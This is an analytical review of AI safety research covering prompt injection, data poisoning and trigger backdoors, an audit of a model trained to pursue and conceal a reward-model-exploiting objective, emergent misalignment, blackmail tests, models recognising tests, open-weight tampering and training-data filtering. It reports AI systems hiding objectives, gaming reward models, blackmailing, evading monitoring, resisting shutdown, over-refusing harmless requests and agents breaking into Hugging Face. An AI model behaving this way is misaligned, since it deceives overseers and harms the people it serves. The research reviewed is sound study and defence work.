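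Developers train models against known attacks, and this has helped. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describes a slow fall in the success rate of prompt injection, in which an attacker uses crafted input to make a model ignore its safeguards. Skilled attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be only about 7 per cent. A model can therefore look fairly secure in a test that allows one attempt and still be easy for a persistent attacker to defeat.

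Safety researchers learned from research on image classifiers to test a defence against an attacker who knows about it, and to train models on successful attacks. That research was not about jailbreaks, since an image classifier has no safeguards against misuse. The certified radius for images has no equally useful counterpart for jailbreaks.

Robustness to attack also seems to be a poor guide to misalignment. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found that refusing harmful tasks on AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with resisting jailbreaks, but at only 0.13 with avoiding blackmail or leaks. Nineteen models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in the second case, but the results give no reason to assume that a model that resists misuse will also behave well when its goals conflict with its operator's.

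### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents that end up in a model's training data. Trustworthy AI researchers have long worried about this because a model's reliability depends on its data. It concerns safety researchers because it can create a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, so the model behaves normally in ordinary tests.

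Researchers used to express the amount of data an attacker must poison as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

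One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. An earlier experiment by other researchers had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the data, which for the largest model would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

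Souly and colleagues found a similar result when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

These experiments show that an attacker can plant a backdoor with very little data, but not that the backdoor would survive in a finished product. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic safety training, and in a separate experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. The earlier evidence they cite is mixed. One group found that backdoors survived safety training, but did not scale its training data with model size. Another found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but planted them after pretraining.

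*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests the opposite for a different kind of attack, which has no trigger and shifts the model's general preference for one name over another. With 0.1 per cent poisoned data, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured name 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After standard training to follow instructions, the difference was 7.4 points, about 40 per cent of the original effect. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15 per cent of the effect remained after this training. Larger models may therefore be no harder to poison but easier to clean, at least for some effects. All of these models were much smaller than the most capable ones.

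### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Backdoors show why safety researchers want to look inside a model as well as test its behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried both on a model whose hidden objective they already knew. When developers train a model on human preferences, they normally use a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like. Marks and colleagues invented 52 faults in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, whether or not it belongs there. They trained a language model on documents describing the faults, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to exploit faults it had encountered only in the documents. It had in effect acquired the objective of getting high scores from the reward model, and the researchers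 also trained it not to reveal this.

Four teams who did not know the objective then had three days to find it, and three succeeded. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking the model in conversation, and examining its internal activity with sparse coding. The fourth team failed. It could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

This is encouraging evidence that an audit can find an unintended goal. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams could combine several methods and the training data contained documents describing the faults. There might be no such documents for an objective that arose by accident. The experiment is still a better test than asking users whether an explanation seems helpful, because the organisers could check whether the teams were right. Research on explanations for ordinary users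 could use the same design, for instance by planting a fault such as the skin classifier's reliance on scars and seeing whether doctors find it.

### When a narrow flaw spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code, which looks like a problem of reliability and security, could also produce misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. They then asked it open questions unrelated to programming. On a set of selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model said, for example, that AI should enslave humans, and it gave malicious advice.

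As a control, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same kind of insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user said the code was for a computer security class. That model did not become misaligned, so the flaws in the code were not enough to cause the change. One plausible explanation is that the first model learned to act like an assistant that harms its users, while the second learned to do what the user had asked.

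Bengio and colleagues cite the finding as a sign that training for one harmful purpose can affect behaviour in unrelated areas. It is probably the clearest case in which a fault that trustworthy AI researchers study leads to one that alignment researchers fear. A developer who removes insecure code from training data to make a product more reliable may also protect its alignment. But the 20 per cent figure comes from questions chosen because they brought out the effect, and the training data consisted entirely of bad examples. Ordinary data with a few flawed programs may not have this effect.

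### Training on human preferences

The most common way to align a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that would get high ratings. Bengio and colleagues warn that the ratings can be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically mistaken. Such training could therefore improve some aspects of trustworthiness and damage others.

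In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju measured how training on human preferences affects a model's trustworthiness. They trained four open models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on a widely used collection of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. On average, performance on a test of moral judgement improved by about 31 per cent, but truthfulness fell by about 25 per cent, leakage of private information rose by about 12 per cent, and agreement with stereotypes rose by about 150 per cent. The models were small and are now old, and their developers would not have relied on one general collection of preferences for a commercial product. The results show that preference training does not guarantee trustworthiness, but they do not show that it necessarily reduces it.

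The comparison of chat and base models in *Safetywashing* is less direct, because chat models have had other training besides preference training. The chat models' calibration error was on average 11.5 per cent higher than the base models'. Sycophancy rose with capability almost as strongly among the base models (capability had a correlation of −0.66 with the safety score) as among the chat models (−0.67). Preference training is often blamed for sycophancy, since people may reward answers that agree with them. It may make sycophancy worse, but it does not look like the only cause.

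Developers can also produce an assistant that people like without making it safe. *RSI Arena* tested ten models trained by AI agents whose task instructions did not mention safety. Three refused only 54 to 64 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 99 per cent for NVIDIA's own version. Another had the lowest measured risk but refused 22.8 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 2.4 per cent for NVIDIA's. Nine of the ten scored higher than NVIDIA's version for honesty on MASK. It would be hard to say which model was the most aligned without first deciding which property matters most.

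### From the laboratory to more capable systems

A safety benchmark can only detect the kinds of failure it was designed to test for. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent covered only risks that people already knew about and could describe in advance. Seventy-nine per cent relied on pass or fail rates, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm.

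A pass rate is also a poor guide to how often harm will occur. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 98 per cent of requests about self-harm and 85 per cent of requests for sexual content. But requests for sexual content were over 100 times as common. By this formula, about one in 110 of all messages would be a request for sexual content that the model answers, compared with about one in 90,000 for self-harm. (Yu and colleagues print a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from their formula.) The estimate does not measure whether anyone came to harm.

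Extrapolating to more capable systems is harder still, because trends can reverse. When TruthfulQA was new, larger models did worse on it because they had learned more of people's misconceptions, but even larger models later did better. A forecast based on the early results would have got the direction wrong, and the same could happen with current findings on honesty, sycophancy or poisoning.

AI agents can also recognise that an action is unsafe and take it anyway. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares 40 benchmarks and reports this behaviour in several of them. Instructions to be careful reduced unsafe behaviour by only about 5 to 10 per cent. A more capable model may therefore do better on tests of safety knowledge without behaving more safely.

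A model may also get better at recognising a test. MASK avoids names such as "ABC Company" and "John Doe" because a model might infer from them that nobody would really be deceived. Wang and colleagues used openly fictional blackmail scenarios, so a model's behaviour in them may not carry over to real work. Apollo Research could not draw firm conclusions from its tests of Claude 4.6 for a similar reason. If a model behaves well whenever a situation looks like a test, more tests of the same kind will add little information, just as ordinary tests miss a backdoor if they do not contain its trigger.

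Looking inside the model might help, since the auditors in the experiment by Marks and colleagues did not have to rely on what the model said about itself. But they could confirm their answer because researchers had planted the objective. Auditors who find nothing in an ordinary model have no such way to check whether they missed something.

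## Arguments over whether openness helps or hurts safety

Outsiders can examine a model much more thoroughly if they have its weights. In the auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues, the only team that failed to find the model's hidden objective had no access to its weights or training data. But anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. People who accept both facts still disagree about whether open-weight models make AI safer.

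### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The dispute became political in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies.

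The industry responded with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. The trade site PPC Land reported 77 signatory organisations at publication, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August, including OpenAI, which had joined later. The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of a released model and cannot easily trace modified versions. But they thought a ban was the wrong response, and asked US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions.

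Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", replied to the letter three days later. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control over their own systems. But he doubted that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

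Both sides have money at stake. Many of the signatories sell the chips or cloud computing that open models run on. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and some people had accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business.

### What openness offers

The signatories' main argument about safety is based on open-source software. Programmers all over the world read its code and repair its faults, and the signatories expect open models to benefit in the same way. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

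The comparison with software works better for finding faults than for fixing them. Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer can read the faulty line in a program. Attackers can also study the weights, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they may use an open model to find weaknesses that it shares with similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) write that published weights allow some kinds of scrutiny but do not guarantee that anyone carries them out.

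A stronger argument for openness is that research depends on it. Researchers need a model's weights for much of interpretability, and others can repeat an experiment only if the model is still available. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire closed models, and that safeguards prevent some studies, such as simulations of how people use abusive language online.

The best reply is that researchers do not need everyone else to have the weights too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers can keep many of the benefits of openness by giving access to vetted researchers and auditors. Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety and governance, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. But a developer usually chooses who gets vetted access, and it may not choose its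 harshest critics.

Defenders sometimes need a model that no one else can switch off or restrict. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, Hugging Face staff tried to investigate using closed models. The models' safeguards wrongly classified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff switched to open-weight models, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports. A closed-model company could offer approved defenders a less restricted version, but defenders would have to arrange access before an emergency.

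This argument is much weaker for biology. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take years even in the best case. He compares that defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. Vaccinating a population takes far longer than repairing software, which a company can do in days.

Openness may also keep power from concentrating in a few companies. The signatories call a small number of closed models "single points of failure". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees government restrictions on open models as the greater danger because they could harm innovation and liberty. It argues that open models make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information.

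Companies that release models still depend on the few that make chips. Kapoor and colleagues think open models can increase competition among applications but are unlikely to do so in computing hardware. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) treats the overall effect on market concentration as an open question, partly because a company that gives away a popular model can end up setting the industry's standards. Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. Open weights offer little protection against that, because the government could train its best model in secret.

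### What a developer gives up

A developer can publish a model's weights at any time but can never take them back. If nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is, this is a good reason to wait. Websites can remove their copies, which stops many casual users, but determined people can find the model elsewhere or keep their own copy.

Supporters of openness can reply that closed weights could be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but it warned that data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A stolen model would also be more capable than most models that companies choose to release. Keeping weights closed therefore lets a company put off the decision to release them only as long as its security holds.

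A company that hosts a model can limit its use, look for suspicious activity, close accounts, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the company loses all these powers over any copy that someone downloads. According to CBS News, Anthropic disclosed that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could discover this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on. It banned the accounts and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards.

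Monitoring closed models has limits. Someone who asks a model to find flaws in a program may want to repair them or exploit them, and the company often cannot tell which. Some monitoring of open models is also possible. The largest ones need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies, and those companies know what models their customers run. But they cannot monitor people who can afford their own hardware, who may be the people most worth watching.

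Removing an open model's safeguards takes some skill, but Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can do it and publish the result for ordinary users to download, so only one group needs that skill. Open models should in fairness be compared with closed models as they really are, and skilled attackers can bypass the safeguards of closed models too. But the developer of a closed model can respond to such an attack by strengthening its filters for everyone, which the developer of an open model cannot do.

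The same difficulty applies to accidental faults. If a developer finds that its open model gives dangerous medical advice, it can publish a corrected version, but a hospital that built a system on the old one may never install it. Many applications can inherit a fault from one popular model and fail together. Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can also accidentally weaken its safeguards.

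Kapoor and colleagues make a good case that openness may make it less likely that everything fails at once. Thousands of organisations that rely on one closed model share its faults, whereas organisations that adapt an open model may end up with systems that fail in different ways. They can also keep a version that works instead of accepting whatever the provider changes, although openness makes faults harder to repair everywhere.

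### Marginal risk, step by step

These arguments often go wrong because one person describes what an attacker could do with an open model and another replies that the attacker could do it already. Kapoor and colleagues designed a method for settling such disagreements. It estimates the marginal risk of open models in six steps, and they applied it in early 2024 to two kinds of misuse:

| Step | Fake sexual images of real people | Automated search for software flaws |
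|---|---|---|
| Threat | Individuals or groups make images of people they know or of public figures | Hackers, small groups or states look for a way into a system |
| Existing risk | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one automated service made over 100,000 images of women | Attackers already had automated tools, some of them free |
| Existing defences | Social media sites can remove images, and a nonprofit coordinates removals | Defenders can run the same tools first and pay people to report flaws |
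| Added risk | Considerable: someone can adapt an open model to a particular victim, and non-experts can then use it | Low: no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models |
| Ease of defence | Hard: the models run on a laptop, although sites can remove adapted versions | Easier: defenders know their own systems better and can use AI too |
| Uncertainty | Whether new laws will work when images spread through private channels | Whether defenders will keep access to the best tools |

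The step-by-step method shows why the same property, such as a developer's inability to withdraw a model, can matter greatly for one threat and little for another. Kapoor and colleagues used it to assess seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out a step or covered it only in part. These studies may still be correct, but on their own they did not establish that open models had increased the risk.

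The low rating for software flaws is out of date because AI systems have become effective hackers since 2024, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Anyone using the method today would have to reassess the added risk and whether defenders still have the advantage.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release or the downsides of withholding it, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has foreseen. They deliberately left out scenarios in which AI takes over, so a low marginal risk in their sense does not address the worries of many core safety researchers.

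### The baseline problem

Marginal risk depends on what the assessor compares the new model with. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of success with today's tools. Ten companies then release open models in turn, and each model raises that chance by two percentage points. Every company compares its model with the one before and reports, correctly, that it has added only two points. After the tenth release, the attacker's chance is 30 per cent, 20 points higher than before the first.

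If a regulator allowed any release that added no more than three points to the existing risk, all ten models would pass. If the regulator instead compared each model with the original 10 per cent, it would stop the second, which takes the total increase to four points. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open release against the last one a "slippery slope".

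Using a fixed baseline can mean stopping a release even when a rival has already published an equally dangerous model, which does little to protect anyone and denies people the new model's benefits. The moving baseline is the right one for estimating how much difference a single release makes, but a government that wants to limit the total risk also needs to apply a fixed one to every developer.

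An open release can add risk even when an attacker could already get the same help from a closed model, because the company behind the closed model can notice the attacker and cut off access, or withdraw the model altogether.

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that other leading open models did about as well. Releasing it therefore seemed to add little risk. But the best models on the test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the total risk may have been considerable even though no single release had added much.

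### The answer depends on the risk

| Risk | How open weights can make it worse | How they can help |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Attackers can remove safeguards and work unobserved | Defenders can adapt a model and run it themselves |
| Accident | Corrections do not reach every copy | More people can find faults, and users can fix their own copies |
| Loss of control | Nobody can shut down every copy | More researchers can study how to prevent it |
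| Concentration of power | A popular open model can entrench its developer | Users depend less on a few companies and governments |

Much of the disagreement about misuse is over when to act. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes himself as neutral about open weights. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly to the first one. If criminals use open models for hacking, they may cause billions of dollars of damage, but governments will then step in. He expects a similar warning from bioterrorism, because AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. A superintelligent system planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was ready, so people must prepare for that in advance. Alexander would therefore rather save his political influence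 for that danger.

Alexander concedes that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so there may be no small attack before a large one becomes possible. A ban after the first attack would stop new releases, but it would not remove the models people had already downloaded. His plan is reasonable if models improve in small steps, because those already in circulation could then only be used for attacks little worse than the first. It is much riskier if one release brings a large jump in dangerous capabilities.

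Tse and colleagues find "no substantial evidence" that open release poses a greater risk of loss of control than closed release. They leave loss of control off their list of risks that openness increases, and promise to add it if such evidence appears. Z.AI publishes the weights of its own models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the claim is accurate in a narrow sense, since no one has seen an open model escape human control and cause a catastrophe.

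But there could hardly be such evidence yet. No model, open or closed, has caused such a catastrophe, so nobody can compare the two kinds of release from experience. Tse and colleagues also warn that an open model's flaws, including an ability to evade monitoring, can spread to systems that people build on it. They class this as an accident risk, though it could easily contribute to a loss of control.

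Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues by contrast that releasing a model's weights makes its use harder for governments to control. Training one of the most capable models may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, which a government could find and monitor. Running the finished model takes only a few, and the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. A government that wanted to stop people from using a dangerous open model would therefore have to control even small groups of chips.

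The danger would be greater if a model could, without human help, obtain computing power, copy itself to new machines and resist being shut down. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet. Even those might fail, because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

Barnett's reasoning also shows that much of the danger arises when a developer trains a model, even before any release. If a company never published a dangerous model, other countries still could not verify that it had deleted every copy. Alexander adds that no company knows how to align highly capable AI, so a company's control over a closed model is not enough to make it safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could at least stop them, which would have been much harder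 if thousands of people had been running copies.

Alexander also takes some comfort from closed models' lead over open ones, which he puts at about six months. If the closed models were aligned and an open one proved dangerous, they could give warning and help people prepare. This depends on the leading models being trustworthy and on people using the six months well. Openness might make a loss of control harder to reverse, and on balance that possibility deserves more weight than the current lack of evidence suggests.

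### Tiered release

Some researchers think a model's danger should determine how openly its developer may release it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, argue in *Beyond the Binary* that openness should depend on demonstrated safety instead of ideology or commercial pressure. They warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they propose stricter conditions for more advanced systems and suggest that developers might give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes.

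Tse and colleagues divide releases into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or to selected users. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. They recommend judging an open model by the most dangerous version that a skilled team could make from it, and setting a lower capability limit for it than for a closed model.

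Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave more people access through an API and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A developer can change its plans between stages, which it can't do if it publishes the weights on the first day.

The middle tier, in which only selected users receive a model's weights, is the hardest to enforce. Meta meant to restrict who could use the weights of its first LLaMA model in 2023, but people soon shared them more widely. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading beyond a small group, but could hardly verify that no other copies existed. Keeping the model on the developer's own computers and giving users access to it there avoids this problem, but gives them less freedom to modify it.

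Any system of tiers also depends on good tests and on cooperation between countries. Good testing is difficult when models can recognise the tests. Amodei, who would exempt less capable models from the mandatory tests he proposes, accepts that even the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might, because biological weapons threaten China too.

The letter's signatories and the supporters of tiers mostly disagree about the burden of proof. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Özcan and colleagues want credible evidence of safety before a release. The signatories' rule is reasonable for models whose worst effects people could repair afterwards. For models that might help someone cause a pandemic, it is better to ask for evidence of safety before release, because nobody could undo the release or the harm.

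### Publishing methods

Whether researchers should publish their methods is a separate question from whether companies should release weights. Released weights give people a finished model, while a paper on a better training method may help anyone with enough chips to build one. Alexander opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open because he assumed advanced AI would consist of algorithms that could leak and let anyone become a leading developer. He worries less about open weights because most people who download a model lack the means to build a better one.

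Barnett thinks published methods still matter because they reduce the number of chips a developer needs. He cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 after three years at the lowest rate, or about three after two years at the highest. Limits on large training runs would then no longer stop people from building dangerous models. He is also concerned about papers on distributed training, which spreads the work over many small groups of chips that a government might not notice. If governments decided to restrain AI, he would want them to restrict research on distributed training and on general capabilities.

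Such restrictions would be hard to enforce, as Barnett acknowledges, since researchers could move abroad and governments could run secret programmes. The restrictions could also harm safety research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it safer and more useful, so officials would struggle to decide which papers to restrict. Other developers also need to know how a safeguard works before they can test or adopt it. The case for openness is therefore strongest for safety evaluations and safeguards, and weakest for methods that mainly make powerful models cheaper to train.

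Keeping methods secret would not stop all of a company's progress from spreading either. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, lets a developer copy some of a closed model's abilities without access to its weights or training methods. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a normal research technique but want targeted legal measures against unlawful copying. Amodei wants governments to stop industrial-scale distillation because he believes it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the best American models.

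## Experiments on safeguards in open-weight models

Tse and colleagues advise judging an open model by the most dangerous version a skilled team could make from it. This advice raises two questions that experiments can help answer: how well the model's safeguards survive deliberate changes to its weights, which researchers call tamper resistance, and how much the model's help would improve what people can do.

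### Why refusal training is easy to undo

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when developers train it to predict trillions of words of text. They then fine-tune it on far fewer examples to answer helpfully and refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning mostly changes which abilities the model uses and leaves the abilities themselves in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that described fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" on top of a model's capabilities. A model that refuses to answer a question about a dangerous virus may therefore still contain the answer. Removing the refusal takes little data or computation because the model does not have to learn anything new.

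In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reduced the refusals of OpenAI's model gpt-oss to nearly zero without making it less capable. Other developers' models are no harder to change. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were. They counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge by a tenth or less, since a badly damaged model may agree to everything but give useless answers. Without this limit, one model's knowledge score fell from 59 to 18 per cent. Even within the limit, tampering raised every model's score for harmful answers above 0.74.

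Harmless fine-tuning also weakened safeguards, though much less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. In a smaller experiment, larger models were no more resistant. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version 0.83. The scores do not measure whether anyone could have carried out the instructions in the answers.

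### Tamper-resistant training and unlearning

Some developers try to make safeguards harder to remove. In tamper-resistant training, they simulate attacks on the model and adjust its weights so that the attacks fail. They also use unlearning, which tries to remove hazardous knowledge from the model. One unlearning method is circuit breaking, which trains the model so that hazardous text produces internal activity unrelated to what it produced before, while the model processes harmless text as usual.

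The inventors of these defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers carried out the attacks. One reason for the difference is that a defence may resist the attacks its inventors tried but fail against others. The result can also depend on small choices in the attacker's training setup.

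Hossain and colleagues' tests support this less favourable view. A well-known defence called TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but the model's knowledge score fell from about 45 to 18 per cent before anyone attacked it. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. When they applied seven defences themselves, two reduced the Llama models' knowledge scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, about what guessing would give. Four others left average harmfulness within 0.04 of an undefended model's on two of the three models tested.

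Several of these defences were designed for weaker attacks, and some worked better against those attacks. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness after a weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but it only reduced another model's harmfulness to 0.41. Such a defence might help a company that hosts a model and limits how customers can fine-tune it, but it is much less useful once attackers have the weights and can train for as long as they like.

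Unlearning has a similar weakness. According to Tse and colleagues, it tends to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Similarly, when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection that circuit breaking had provided soon disappeared. The models must have kept their knowledge of hazardous biology, because the Wikipedia text was unrelated and could not have taught it to them.

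### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop models from learning hazardous material. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of either unfiltered or filtered text. The filter searched for terms on a list compiled from 24,453 documents about hazardous biology. More than 90 per cent of the training documents had too few of these terms to need further checks, and the stricter version of the filter discarded the rest. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents used late in training and kept those it classed as harmless. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

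The researchers tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, which cover knowledge related to weapons without being dangerous themselves. They first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46 per cent. On a version in which the models could not compare the answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

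The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back. This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive the release of a model's weights.

Ten thousand steps is still a modest amount of training. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and its 300 million tokens were less than a thousandth of the text used to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more, but they think good data would be harder to get. The WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous information would require more expertise. That obstacle would matter most to novices and small groups,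 since a state weapons programme might already have the data.

A filtered model can also use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and put a passage containing the answer in each prompt. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the passages until the researchers also fine-tuned them, a combination that defeated every defence they tried. The weakness is less serious when the information is easy to find, because a person could read the passage without the model's help. It is more serious if the model can explain a difficult paper or combine several. Casper and colleagues note that human experts find answers in their field better than other people do, but that nobody has directly tested whether large models that know a subject have the same advantage.

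The researchers also added false information about hazardous biology to the training data. This gave no clear benefit beyond filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents made the models more familiar with biological terms.

These results come from fairly small models that had not been trained as assistants, and the questions tested knowledge, not the ability to plan or troubleshoot an experiment. Stephen Casper and Kyle O'Brien led both "Deep Ignorance" and the review of open problems, so the review's favourable view of filtering is not independent confirmation.

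### Newer work on filtering

Some researchers have since tested whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Rathi and Radford on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced knowledge of the unwanted subject more in the larger models. This result is encouraging, but the most capable open models are hundreds of times larger than those tested.

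Filtering is already the usual safeguard for models trained on biological sequences. The developers of Evo 2, which works with DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Other researchers then improved some of its hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. There is no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody can tell how much difference the filter made. The protein study is designed to avoid this problem by comparing models of several sizes trained with different amounts of filtering. It also measures how much computing it takes to recover the lost ability.

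*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering individual tokens, which could spare the harmless parts of a document. It suggests that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. The company could make the complete model by adding the missing material to the filtered one later, instead of training from scratch. That would be fairly efficient for the developer but, according to the paper, still quite expensive for an attacker.

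OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous material out of the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was still about as good at biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which did about as well on general tests and had not had its biology data cut in this way. Casper and colleagues treat this as a case of failed filtering, but the remaining data still contained a lot of biology, so the comparison is weak evidence about what happens when a developer removes a subject almost completely.

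### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. Some facts about dangerous viruses are like this. A model can't easily work them out from unrelated text, and a developer can remove most of the specialist papers that contain them without making the model much worse at other things.

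Filtering training data seems less reliable for removing general tendencies than for removing knowledge of rare facts. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. A model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without knowing any rare facts, and it may even need examples of harmful behaviour to learn what to avoid.

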